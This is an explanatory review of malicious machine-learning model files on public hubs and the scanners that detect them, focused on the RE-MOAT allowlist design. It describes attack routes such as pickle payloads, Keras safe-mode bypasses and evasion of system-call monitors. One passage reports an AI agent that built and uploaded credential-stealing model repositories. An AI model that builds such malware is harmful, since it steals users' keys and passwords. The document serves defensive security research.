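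*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports how common custom loading code is on five model hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) contained it. The shares were 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub and all 16 on OpenMMLab relied on it.

The researchers then traced which Python files would run during loading and kept 67,009 of 128,487. They ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none of the four reported anything in that code. Nobody knows how much of the code is malicious, if any, so this result can't be used as a miss rate. The tools mainly look for payloads inside model files, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the Python files are safe.

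Tools for analysing ordinary source code did report problems, but mostly of a different kind. Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, chiefly for loading data in unsafe ways, which may be careless rather than malicious. YARA, which matches files against signatures of known malware and other file types, flagged 7%. More than four-fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics format, so those matches were not evidence of malware.

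When Siddiq and colleagues compared the five hubs in October 2025, only Hugging Face had comprehensive automated scanning, and none isolated custom code while a model loaded. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution, which is feasible with 16 repositories. Users often have to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's code, and some thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata.

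An attack of this kind appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026, and JFrog reported it the same day. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malicious repositories. Nobody has identified the person directing it. The first repository posed as a version of Meta's Llama model. Its configuration pointed to Python files that ran before the library read any weights and stole passwords and access keys. Two pickle files in the repository contained the same payload, but PyTorch's default restricted loading would have blocked them.

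Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim other than the agent, which had uploaded its own keys to the internet in its first test.

The Python files in these repositories could run only if the user allowed custom code, but a similar safeguard failed in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaws, which Zafran Security found. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a repository could pass the check and still run its custom code. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in May 2026.

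### Can the rules keep up?

Scanner developers can reply that the right rule would prevent each of these misses. They can add a missing callable, support another archive layout, or scan Python files as well as weights. Protect AI's rule for CVE-2025-1550 caught the exploit. The antivirus check by Nambiar and colleagues, described earlier, also supports this argument. The 64 general engines that missed all five malicious models, including those from Kaspersky and CrowdStrike, look for other kinds of software. PickleScan, which has rules made for pickles, detects such files easily.

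The reply is strongest for packaging, because a framework accepts a finite number of archive layouts and a developer can find them by reading its source code. Supporting those layouts still takes continual work, because frameworks change and each scanner needs its own support for each layout. Even ModelAudit, which covers the most formats of the four static scanners, caught only half of the loading-path cases.

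Lists of callables are harder to complete because anyone can publish a new Python package. For TensorAbuse, the problem is false positives. ModelAudit already had rules that matched all four attacks, but they were useless because they also matched benign models. Adding similar rules would produce more false positives, so scanners would need the more detailed analysis of arguments that Zhu and colleagues proposed.

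Flaws in loaders pose a different problem, because nobody can write a specific rule for a flaw before it is found. Before CVE-2025-1550 was disclosed, a scanner could have caught the exploit only with a more general rule, such as one that rejected every layer from outside Keras. That rule would also have rejected harmless models with custom layers. After a disclosure, users remain exposed until their scanner has the new rule or they install the repaired framework, and many are slow to update. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the next two versions, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads, were both from 2023.

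Allowlists reduce the need to predict attacks if they check the object itself, not just its name. Hydra's developers responded to Unit 42's findings with a denylist of dangerous function names, which an attacker can get around by reaching the same function under another name. NeMo's developers instead import the object first, then check whether it belongs to an approved module or class. This is a much better defence, but it protects only NeMo. Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face in October 2025, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Each library would need an allowlist suited to its own models.

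Dynamic tools also need upkeep. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst can add a new framework to their tool in one or two working days, covering both loading and inference. They tested several versions of the same frameworks without changing the rules, though they accept that a major change to a framework could require new ones.

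## The argument for watching effects on the host, phase by phase

An attacker who wants a private SSH key has to read it and send it somewhere, whichever format the malicious file uses. A rule about host effects could therefore catch the theft without mentioning pickles, Keras layers or archive layouts. Digregorio and colleagues develop this idea in their 2026 paper on dynamic analysis. Their argument comes down to three premises:

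1. An attack on the host must interact with the host.
2. Benign models that one framework runs in one lifecycle phase interact with the host in only a few ways, which are much the same from model to model.
3. An attack needs at least one interaction that is not among those few.

If all three hold, a short allowlist for each framework and phase can separate malicious models from benign ones, whatever the file format.

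### Expected, unexpected and malicious actions

The paper calls each interaction with the host an action. A is the set of all actions. The actions expected in a given context form a subset E, and the remaining, unexpected actions form the set U, which is A without E. The paper defines M, the set of malicious actions meant to harm the system, as a subset of U.

For ordinary software, the expected set might come from a specification, typical use or an administrator's policy. For a model, the context is a pair of framework and phase, such as PyTorch loading or Keras inference, and the expected set for that pair is its execution boundary. A model whose behavior falls outside the boundary is suspect. Digregorio and colleagues give the example of a model that connects to a remote server while a framework loads it from a local file.

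U is larger than M because some unexpected actions are harmless, and a benign model that performs one of them causes a false positive. The aim is to make U as small as possible while still covering M. A false negative occurs when an attack uses only actions in E. The paper's definition excludes that case, but an actual allowlist may contain an entry that an attacker can use. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on real allowlists and real attacks, not on the definition.

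An action has to include its context. If "read a file" were a single action, it would have to be in E, because every model load reads a weights file. A model that read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, would then do nothing unexpected. Removing the action from E would flag every model. If the action includes the path, E can contain reading `model.pt` without also containing reading `/etc/passwd`. Reading `model.pt` and writing to it are also different actions.

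Too much detail is also a problem, because a list of exact file names might fit only one model. An entry such as "read files in the model's folder" is more useful.

Frameworks differ enough to need separate allowlists. While loading a model, Keras may start `uname`, a program that reports the operating system's name. The allowlist for loading PyTorch models doesn't permit any program to start.

### Why models might behave alike

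Premise 2 would be false for ordinary software, because expected behavior differs between programs. A text editor is expected to write to a note when the user saves it, and not to `/etc/passwd`. One editor may use a cache folder that another never touches, a backup program may read nearly every file on the machine, and a browser connects to servers all day. A single list of expected behavior broad enough for all of them would permit many attacks, so each program needs its own list.

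Digregorio and colleagues argue that a model file is a variation within what its framework can do, not a separate program in this sense. Two image classifiers may have different layers and weights, but the same framework code reads both files. The classifiers differ mainly in their arithmetic, which needs no system calls. An analyst could therefore write one list and use it for many models.

This reasoning has a gap, because a framework can do much more than most models need. The TensorFlow operations that TensorAbuse exploits are one example. Benign models that share a framework are alike only if they also use a small and similar part of it. Whether they do depends on what people build, and has to be established by observation.

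The premise is also weaker for models that come with their own Python code. These models can do anything Python can, so their behavior may be as varied as that of ordinary software. Such models are a small minority on Hugging Face.

### Earlier work on intrusion detection

Security researchers have tried to define the normal behaviour of programs for decades. A host-based intrusion detection system monitors activity on a machine and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. It can look for the signatures of known attacks, which is called misuse detection, or for departures from normal behaviour, which is called anomaly detection. Digregorio and colleagues describe their approach as a form of anomaly detection.

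Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) published an influential early version in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded which system calls followed one another within a short distance while a program ran normally, then looked for combinations that were not in the record. In their small example, a program makes eight calls, which form 18 pairs up to three places apart. Replacing one call with another produces four pairs that the normal run did not contain, a mismatch of 22%.

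Their main test used sendmail, a mail server. They sent it 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries in the profile. Attacks on sendmail produced mismatches of 0.3% to 5.3%.

The researchers also compared other programs with sendmail's profile. A normal run of ftp, a file transfer program, had a mismatch of 29% to 35%, far higher than any of the attacks. So a harmless program can look much stranger than an attack if the profile belongs to a different program. Digregorio and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by treating all the models in a framework–phase pair as one program.

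Forrest and colleagues assumed that a program's calls follow consistent patterns in normal use and that exploiting a security hole produces some unusual patterns. These assumptions closely resemble premises 2 and 3. Their profiles left out the arguments of each call, so opening a weights file and opening a password file looked the same. They contrasted their method with one by Ko, Fink and Levitt, who wrote formal specifications of the calls and arguments a program was allowed to use. An execution boundary is more like those specifications than like the learned sequences.

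### The trouble with false alarms

Anomaly detection has long had a reputation for false alarms. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that critics often made this complaint about early systems that profiled users, because people behave erratically. Programs are more regular, but the same program can still behave differently at different sites. When the researchers profiled lpr, a printing program, at two universities, only 29% of the system-call sequences in one profile also appeared in the other.

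The problem is worse because attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of precision on a model hub. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, even a detector that catches every intrusive record must wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records.

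The same calculation shows how similar benign models have to be. RE-MOAT, the tool that Digregorio and colleagues built to test their argument, found 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face. If those were the only malicious files, a scanner could wrongly flag no more than 23 of the other 77,951, or about three in 10,000, for at least half of its flags to be correct. Premise 2 therefore has to hold with almost no exceptions.

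Ali and Case note that one loading call can cause thousands of system calls. Most of these repeat a few kinds of action, and once a kind is on the list, every repetition passes. The risk of a wrong flag is therefore not independent from call to call. If it were, a load that made 1,000 system calls would meet this target only if the risk per call were below about three in ten million.

### Why observe at the operating-system boundary

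A monitor could instead sit inside the framework and record which functions a model uses. Digregorio and colleagues reject this option because an attacker can misuse the framework's own code. A record of the operations in TensorAbuse would look much like the record of an ordinary model. An attacker could also manipulate a monitor inside Keras, much as CVE-2025-9906 allows safe mode to be turned off during loading. A monitor outside the framework can still observe the system calls that these attacks produce.

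However, a system call does not show what caused it. The thousands of calls during a load may come from the framework, graphics card setup, other packages or the model itself. Digregorio and colleagues do not try to separate the model's actions from the framework's, because an attacker can use either. Ali and Case consider attribution essential, and their tool, ModelShield, adds labels inside the framework that link each system call to the operation that caused it.

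In the study by Nambiar and colleagues, a harmless PyTorch model opened a network socket, an endpoint for communication, while it was loading. Digregorio and colleagues found a socket call during the loading of another harmless model and traced it to a networking library brought in by a chain of imports. If such imports count as part of loading, harmless models seem to use the network, and premise 2 looks doubtful. RE-MOAT completes the imports before it starts monitoring, so the call falls outside the phase. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on where the analyst sets the start of a phase.

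### What static and dynamic analysis cannot decide

Neither kind of scanner can be perfect. Results by Alan Turing and Henry Rice imply that all interesting properties of program behaviour are undecidable in common programming languages (Møller and Schwartzbach, *Static Program Analysis*, 2020). This means that no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

No scanner can always tell whether a program will ever send out a private file. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Someone could take a program that never sends out a private file and add an instruction at the end to send one. The new program would send the file if and only if the original program finished, so the scanner would reveal whether it finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

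Static analysis must therefore approximate. Including behaviour that may never occur (over-approximation) leads to false positives, and leaving out behaviour that may occur (under-approximation) leads to false negatives. Nambiar and colleagues see both errors in existing scanners and associate over-approximation with allowlists and under-approximation with denylists.

The pickle machine has no loops or conditions, so a scanner can follow its instructions to the end. The theorem becomes relevant when a pickle calls a function such as `exec`, which can run any Python program. A scanner can avoid the undecidable question by refusing every file that makes such a call, but it will then reject some harmless files.

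Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* describes dynamic analysis as precise, because it observes a real execution, but unable to generalise to other executions. Testers can't observe every execution because there are infinitely many, so they have to choose which ones to run. One option is to run the model once in each phase, which can reveal a payload that runs during inference, but not one that waits for an input the run doesn't include.

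An execution boundary depends on two samples. Analysts draw up a list of normal behaviour from a sample of benign models, and the scanner will raise false alarms over any normal behaviour missing from that sample. They then judge a suspect model from a sample of its possible runs, so the scanner will miss a payload that none of those runs triggers.

Analysts could derive the list from the framework's source code instead of sampling benign models. A 2008 paper by Forrest and colleagues reviewed work that did this for ordinary programs. This approach eliminated false alarms because the profile included everything the program could legitimately do, but it also allowed rarely used parts of the code, which attackers often exploit. For TensorFlow, such a list would presumably include the file and network operations behind TensorAbuse, which a list based on what benign models actually do can leave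 out.

### What would refute the premises

Premise 1 is the safest because it follows from how system calls work. An attack that stole data from the host without a system call, for instance through a hardware flaw, would refute it. Attacks that only change a model's answers would not refute it, because the premise concerns attacks on the host.

There is considerable evidence for premise 2. RE-MOAT's lists cover five framework–phase pairs and have between 4 and 21 entries each, with only 27 different entries in total. None of the benign files in the Hugging Face survey did anything that was not on these lists. But the survey covered only the loading of PyTorch and Keras models, and the researchers excluded 10,815 files that needed software they had not installed, which seem more likely than most to behave unusually. In a smaller test, the researchers installed ten more libraries and did not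 need to change the lists, which partly answers this concern. RE-MOAT has no list for training, so the premise remains untested in that phase.

Other results count against a single profile of call frequencies, but not necessarily against a single list of actions. Nambiar and colleagues found that system-call frequencies differed between models for different tasks. Their detector learns what is normal from such data, and when Ali and Case ran a version trained on text-generation models on a mixed collection, it flagged all 252 benign files. Frequencies can differ even when the actions are the same. A larger file, for example, takes more calls to read, but reading it is still the same kind of action.

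A common group of benign models that needed the same actions as an attack would be stronger counterevidence. Ali and Case mention models that download their weights over the network. An allowlist that permitted connections to any server would also let an attacker send out stolen data. The assumption that the framework loads the model from a local file excludes this case, so a scanner has to download everything first.

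Ali and Case also question whether the format can be ignored. They regard heavy file activity as normal when loading safetensors, but as a possible sign of a payload when loading a pickle. Including the path in each action largely resolves this, because loading a model in either format may involve reading the model's own files but gives no reason to read the user's keys. The format could not be ignored if benign files in one format needed an action that attackers could exploit in another.

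Premise 3 has had the least demanding tests. RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, but these took conspicuous actions such as reading SSH keys and contacting outside servers, and none was designed to stay within the lists. Attackers adapted to earlier systems. Forrest and colleagues describe an attack that hid eight harmful system calls among 128 dummy calls so that the sequence looked normal. Other attacks kept the sequence and changed only the arguments. An execution boundary is less vulnerable to both methods because it flags a single unexpected action, however many normal ones surround it, and treats the path as part of the action.

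An attacker could still look for a way to do harm using only listed actions. A shared list makes that search easier, because an attacker can study the one list for every PyTorch model in advance. Forrest and colleagues considered the differences between sites a form of protection, since an attacker could not know what was normal on a particular machine. If someone finds an attack that uses only listed actions, analysts can narrow the entry it uses, provided that benign models don't need the broader permission. If they do need it, premise 3 is false for that framework and phase.

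## RE-MOAT: an allowlist of system actions for each framework and phase

Digregorio and colleagues turned their three premises into a general design, MOAT, and built a working scanner, RE-MOAT. The scanner loads or runs a model in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and compares the model's actions with a list of actions allowed for that framework and phase. RE-MOAT logs any system call that is not on the list, along with its arguments. It doesn't stop the model, although the MOAT design allows for that.

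RE-MOAT has four parts. Before any scanning, analysts prepare a mapping from system calls to actions and execution boundaries, which list the permitted actions. During a scan, an orchestrator calls the framework and marks the start and end of the phase, while a tracer intercepts the system calls. The mapping and the tracer depend on the operating system, and RE-MOAT works only on Linux with x86-64 processors.

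### From system calls to actions

Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, count 407 system calls in Linux 6.14. Many of these overlap. Four different calls can create a file, for example, and a list that named only three of them would have a gap. RE-MOAT therefore groups the calls into 12 types of action:

| Area | Types of action |
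|---|---|
| Files | Read files or folders; create, change or delete them; execute them |
| Devices | Access hardware, such as a graphics card |
| Network | Create a socket or connect to another machine |
| Processes | Create a process; create a thread; start a different program; communicate with another process; change the process's own state |
| System | Read information about the system; change its settings |

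The arguments also matter, because one call can perform different actions. `mmap` adds a region to a process's memory. RE-MOAT treats this as file access if the region holds a file's contents, but not if the process only requests empty memory. A flag determines whether `clone` creates a new process or a new thread within the existing one. For file access, the action also includes the file's path.

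### Marking where a phase begins and ends

The orchestrator is a small program that uses the framework as a user would. To load a PyTorch model, it calls `torch.load`. It sends its own process a signal (a short notification) immediately before this call and a different one immediately after. The tracer intercepts both signals and records only between them.

Before the first signal, the orchestrator imports the framework, checks for a graphics card and completes other setup. Libraries often postpone some setup until a program first needs it (lazy initialisation), so RE-MOAT runs about 20 of these steps in advance. Otherwise, the record of a load would include them, and the researchers would have to permit network access or accept false alarms from stray socket calls like the one described earlier.

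*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in server software. It recorded the system calls of nine programs, including web servers and databases, with its own tool and with strace, a standard Linux tracing program. Strace starts recording before the program starts, so its lists include calls that only load the program and its basic libraries. The SysComb tool starts recording at the program's entry point and produced shorter lists. All nine programs still passed their test suites when a sandbox enforced the shorter lists after start-up.

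The same experiment supports having a separate list for each phase. When Rossi and colleagues divided the servers' work into four phases, the list for handling requests permitted 22% fewer system calls on average than a single list for the whole run, and the list for shutting down permitted 76% fewer. Out of 535 shellcodes, which are short pieces of attack code, these lists also blocked an average of 98 more per program. The separate lists are stricter because a single list has to permit everything that any phase needs, which is true for models as well as servers.

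Because setup finishes before tracing starts, the tracer doesn't observe anything that happens during setup. This is reasonable for the framework and well-known libraries, which the researchers assume are trustworthy. But the orchestrator would have to wait until tracing had started before loading any Python code that comes with a model, or a payload in that code could run unobserved.

### Tracing with ptrace, eBPF or seccomp

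RE-MOAT's tracer uses ptrace, the Linux feature behind many debuggers. According to the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)*, ptrace lets one process observe and control another, and read or change its memory. At each system call, the kernel pauses the model's process while the tracer identifies the action and checks it against the list. The tracer can read the file path, which the lists require, from the process's memory.

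All this pausing is slow. The tracer has to fetch the details of every call from another process's registers and memory, as *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024) explains. RE-MOAT accesses ptrace through libdebug, a Python debugging library that Digregorio helped to write. According to *Poster* (2025), which introduces the library, libdebug typically handles system calls and breakpoints three to four times faster than Python scripts for GDB, a widely used debugger. However, libdebug still has to switch between processes.

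eBPF avoids those switches by running a small monitoring program inside the kernel. The kernel first verifies that the program will finish and will not access memory outside its bounds. An eBPF program can read file paths, and it can also observe kernel activity below the level of system calls. Loading one normally requires administrator privileges.

Seccomp is a more limited kernel feature that filters a process's system calls. A filter receives each call's number and arguments, but a file path is passed only as a pointer, the memory address where the path is stored. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that a filter can't follow pointers. It can therefore detect that a process is opening a file, but not which file. A seccomp filter could block all network access, but it could not let a model read its weights while stopping it from reading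 a private key.

Rossi and colleagues timed these mechanisms over a million calls to `getpid`, which only asks for the process's identification number.

| Mechanism | Access to file paths | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | 166 ns |
| ptrace | Yes | 11,931 ns |
| eBPF, as used in SysComb | Yes, though SysComb doesn't record them | 297 ns |
| seccomp, deciding in the kernel | No | 217 ns |
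| seccomp, passing calls to another program | Only if that program reads the process's memory | 5,167 ns |

The `getpid` call took about 72 times as long under ptrace as without monitoring, and less than twice as long under eBPF. A real model would slow down less, because `getpid` does almost no work of its own and models spend much of their time on arithmetic. But the measurements don't include the time to read and check a path, so an eBPF version of RE-MOAT would need more than 297 ns per call.

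Houssel and colleagues measured eBPF on larger tasks and found that programs monitoring the start of the relevant system calls added less than 2% to the processor time for accepting network connections or creating processes, and 8% to 9% for creating files. They rate ptrace as poor for both efficiency and visibility. The low visibility rating matters less for RE-MOAT because it concerns events such as network packets and activity inside the kernel, and a model scanner only needs the system calls of the process it started.

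A seccomp filter can also let some calls through immediately and pass the rest to a ptrace tracer. *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* reports that this can substantially reduce the overhead. RE-MOAT could use such a filter to avoid tracing calls that its list always permits.

A malicious process might change a path in its memory after the tracer reads it and before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 Linux system calls take at least one pointer and are exposed to this kind of attack. RE-MOAT is exposed too, because it checks each call at its entry. Seccomp filters avoid the problem by not following pointers. eBPF programs can avoid it by attaching to Linux's security hooks, which are points inside the kernel that a call reaches after the kernel has copied the arguments.

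The choice of hook would also matter if the monitor had to stop a model as well as report it. BPFence, described in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), lets a rule block an action only if a security hook can intercept it. It can only raise an alert for events from other kinds of hook. RE-MOAT only writes a log. Its developers consider ptrace adequate for scanning files before use, but recommend a faster mechanism for continuously monitoring models in service.

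### The list for loading a PyTorch model

While PyTorch loads a model, RE-MOAT permits the process to do the following:

- read files in the Python installation;
- read files in the model's folder;
- create or change files in the temporary locations that PyTorch uses for loading;
- write text to the standard output and error streams, which usually appear on the screen;
- change its own internal state, for example by requesting memory;
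- ask the system for the time.

A load that stays within this list might proceed as follows:

1. The orchestrator imports PyTorch, completes the setup and sends the starting signal.
2. PyTorch opens `model.pt` with `openat`. RE-MOAT maps this to reading a file in the model's folder, which the list permits.
3. PyTorch requests empty memory for the tensors with `mmap`. This changes only the process's own state, so the list permits it.
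4. PyTorch reads the weights and rebuilds the model. The orchestrator sends the closing signal, and the log contains no violations.

Now suppose that `model.pt` contains a pickle that contacts a remote server. PyTorch opens the file in the same way, and nothing looks unusual until the loader reaches the instruction that calls the attacker's function. When this function creates a socket, RE-MOAT maps the `socket` call to network access, finds no entry that permits it, and logs a violation. Trying to connect to the server is a second violation, but the first is enough to flag the file, even if the server is offline. If the function first read a private SSH key, RE-MOAT would flag that too, because the key is outside the folders that the list permits the process to read.

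The Keras and TensorFlow lists permit more reading. Keras may check how much memory the machine has, and TensorFlow may read the processor's description during inference. An intruder might also want that description, but neither framework's lists permit network access, so a model that tried to send it elsewhere would violate the list.

### How the researchers built the lists

Digregorio and colleagues started with 600 harmless models that they generated with a program, 100 in each of six categories:

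- PyTorch models saved whole, as pickles that include the architecture;
- weights for PyTorch models with custom classes;
- weights for models from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library;
- Keras models in the .keras format;
- Keras models in the older H5 format;
- TensorFlow models in the SavedModel format.

Generated models might not use every part of a framework that real models use, so the researchers added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face. They ran these models in the relevant phases and recorded every type of action not yet on the list.

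An analyst then traced the cause of each new action. If the action came from delayed setup, the researchers could move that setup into the orchestrator and leave the action off the list. If the action belonged to the phase, the analyst asked whether a malicious model could abuse the proposed entry. For example, an entry that allowed reading a whole folder might be too broad, and the analyst could replace it with entries for individual files.

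This review matters because a purely automatic method would allow whatever the sample models did. Without the review, even one malicious file could have put a harmful action on the list. The expected number of malicious files among the 1,000 Hugging Face models is only about 0.3, if they were as common there as in the later scan.

RE-MOAT produced five allowlists, each with 4 to 21 entries. They cover loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Many entries appear in more than one list, so there are only 27 distinct ones. An analyst could read these in a few minutes, but judging whether each one is safe takes much longer.

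The lists needed no edits for two versions each of Keras and PyTorch, including PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1. RE-MOAT tested only one version of TensorFlow with its own SavedModel format, so there is less evidence that the TensorFlow list would still work unedited after an update.

### The test on 31 attacks

RE-MOAT could not be tested directly on attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, so its evaluation used older framework versions with known flaws, or turned off the protections that developers had added since. Because RE-MOAT has no rules for particular flaws, it should respond to an attack on a known flaw in an old version much as it would to an attack on a new flaw in a current one.

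The researchers searched the public CVE database for flaws in Keras and PyTorch that fitted their assumptions about the attacker, and found eight. The official demonstrations of these flaws usually did little more than open a shell or write to a test file. The researchers extended them to carry out the four TensorAbuse attacks, which plant a Python file, steal a private file, reveal the victim's internet address, and add a login key. Five flaws supported all four attacks, and the other three each allowed only part of one.

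| Route | Attacks tested | Phase in which the attack runs | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Keras CVEs | 22 | Loading | 22 |
| One PyTorch CVE | 1 | Inference | 1 |
| Keras's TFSMLayer | 4 | Inference | 4 |
| TensorAbuse (TensorFlow) | 4 | Inference | 4 |

RE-MOAT detected all 31, including the TensorAbuse attacks that were hard for static scanners to detect, because it can identify which files a graph's operations access. The Keras and TensorFlow lists allow a model to read from the Python installation, but not to create or change any file. Planting a Python file therefore violates the lists, as does contacting the attacker's server.

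The test gives good evidence that RE-MOAT can detect an attack whichever route it takes. The attacks used ten different routes, and in several cases the harmful code ran inside legitimate framework functions. The evidence about harmful effects is narrower, because all 31 attacks were versions of the same four. For example, once RE-MOAT had caught the theft of a private key through one Keras flaw, it was likely to catch the same theft through another.

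Old flaws are also an imperfect substitute for unknown ones. The researchers finished the lists before they ran the attacks and did not adjust them afterwards, so they could not fit the lists to the results. However, they already knew about several of the flaws when they designed RE-MOAT, and had discovered CVE-2025-1550 themselves. A stricter test would use flaws and payloads from people who did not help build the tool, preferably made public after the lists were complete.

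### How the researchers found the TFSMLayer flaw

One of the ten routes was not public when the researchers tested it. They found it while developing RE-MOAT, when they were studying harmless Keras models that used TFSMLayer, a layer that lets a Keras model use a TensorFlow SavedModel as one of its parts. RE-MOAT logs the paths of the files involved in a violation, and the researchers noticed from these paths that Keras loaded a separate SavedModel along with the main file.

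A SavedModel is a program, so an attacker could put a harmful graph in a separate SavedModel and refer to it from an ordinary-looking .keras file. Keras would load the SavedModel even with safe mode on, and the graph would run when the user asked for a prediction. The researchers reported this privately to the Keras developers, who confirmed the problem and said they already knew about it.

On 13 April 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published a record of what appears to be the same flaw. The record, *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* (2026), describes a bypass of safe mode through TFSMLayer in Keras 3.13.0 that lets an attacker's code run during inference.

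RE-MOAT didn't identify the flaw automatically. The models that led to the discovery were harmless, and a researcher had to recognise that an attacker could use the same mechanism. A log of file paths made that easier than a simple "unsafe" label would have. The people running the test therefore already knew about the flaw behind the four TFSMLayer attacks, although the public did not.

### The scan of Hugging Face

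The 31 attacks test what RE-MOAT can catch. To measure how often it flags harmless models, the researchers collected PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They searched for the words "pytorch" and "keras", kept files with one of five common extensions, and left out those larger than 16 GiB. This gave them 88,789 files from 40,162 repositories.

The researchers turned off the frameworks' own protections, which could have blocked a payload before RE-MOAT observed it. The container also lacked software that 10,815 files needed. Such a file can fail with an error before it does anything harmful, so the researchers excluded these files instead of counting them as safe. That left 77,974 files, or 88% of the collection.

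RE-MOAT flagged 23 files. The researchers inspected each one and confirmed that all were malicious, with payloads that ranged from running a system command to opening a reverse shell.

With no false alarms in roughly 78,000 files, the true false-positive rate is probably below about 0.004%, if the files are typical and independent. That is far below about 0.03%, the highest rate at which half of the flags would be correct when malicious files are this rare. Files from the same repository are often similar, so they are not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

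The files used to build the lists may overlap with those in the scan, since both sets came from Hugging Face. The researchers report building the lists first, but they do not describe removing the 1,000 or so earlier models from the later collection. A model that helped to shape the lists is unlikely to cause a false alarm, so any overlap would make false alarms seem rarer than they are. The effect would be small, because even if all of those models had supplied a file to the scan, they would account for little more than 1% of it, and about 77,000 new files would remain.

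The scan provides much less evidence about missed attacks. The researchers checked the flagged files by hand but not the other 77,951, so nobody knows how many of those were malicious. Ali and Case's tool found malicious files at a similar rate in a different collection, but this does not show that either tool found every malicious file.

The excluded files could also contain attacks. For example, the model that opened a shell through a little-known PyPI package would probably have failed with an error on a machine without that package and been excluded.

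The scan also covered only the loading phase, so it would have missed a payload that runs only during prediction. It did not measure how often harmless models from the hub violate the inference lists. The collection had no SavedModel files, so the false-positive rate for TensorFlow inference remains unmeasured at this scale.

RE-MOAT has no allowlists for training. Training would probably need broader permissions than loading or inference, because training programs regularly save checkpoints and often start extra processes to prepare data. Analysts would have to permit those actions without also letting a malicious model write files or start processes of its own.

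## Other ways to judge a running model: fixed indicators, learned profiles and attack sequences

RE-MOAT flags any action not on its list. Three other tools also run a model in isolation and trace its system calls, but they check the trace differently. ModelTracer searches it for a few suspicious calls. DynaHug compares the number of each kind of call with a learned profile, and ModelShield looks for sequences of steps typical of attacks.

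### ModelTracer's fixed indicators

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes the oldest of the three tools, which later papers call ModelTracer. ModelTracer loads a model in a container and uses Python's own tracing facility to record the Python functions that run, and strace to record the system calls. It needs both because many libraries contain compiled code, which Python's facility cannot follow.

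ModelTracer then searches for names that could indicate an attack. Four are system calls for using the network (`socket` and `connect`), starting a program (`execve`) and changing a file's permissions (`chmod`). It also looks for the Python functions `exec` and `eval`. If any of these names appears, a researcher reads the trace and decides whether the model is malicious.

Casey and colleagues ran ModelTracer on 12,973 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 86, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a backdoor to an outside server, all using the same code but different addresses. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed a taunt.

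The other 72 flags were false alarms, all raised because the process opened a socket, attached it to the loopback address, which reaches only the machine itself, and immediately closed it. The researchers interpreted this as a test of the machine's network software. It is probably the same stray socket call that Digregorio and colleagues later traced to an imported networking library.

ModelTracer wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless models, but these made up 84% of its flags. Ignoring sockets on the loopback address would have removed all 72 false alarms without losing any of the 14 malicious models. Applying that rule requires a call's arguments as well as its name. Casey and colleagues similarly concluded from their results that a detector has to consider the purpose of a system call as well as which call it is.

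A short list can also miss attacks. ModelTracer's doesn't include opening, reading or writing files, so a payload that only wrote a Python file for another program to import could go unnoticed. The researchers examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no missed attacks, but this is weak evidence. If undetected malicious models were as common as detected ones, about one in a thousand, a sample that size would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

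Having a person review each flag is reasonable in a study but harder in regular use. In *The Model Is the Malware*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, Ali and Case point out that automated systems may choose and load models without human review. Such systems need a tool that can reach a verdict by itself.

### How DynaHug learns a profile

Nambiar and colleagues published DynaHug in April 2026. It learns what harmless models usually do and flags models that behave too differently, without using a list of good or bad calls.

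An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both harmless and malicious models. Hubs have millions of harmless models but few known malicious ones, and future attacks may not resemble those. One-class learning needs only harmless examples for training. It draws a boundary around most of them and treats anything outside as an anomaly.

DynaHug learns a separate boundary for each task, such as text generation, on the assumption that models for the same task behave alike. For each task, the researchers took the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models on Hugging Face, since popular models are less likely to be malicious. They left out any the hub's scanners had marked unsafe. They then loaded each model in a container and used strace to count its system calls.

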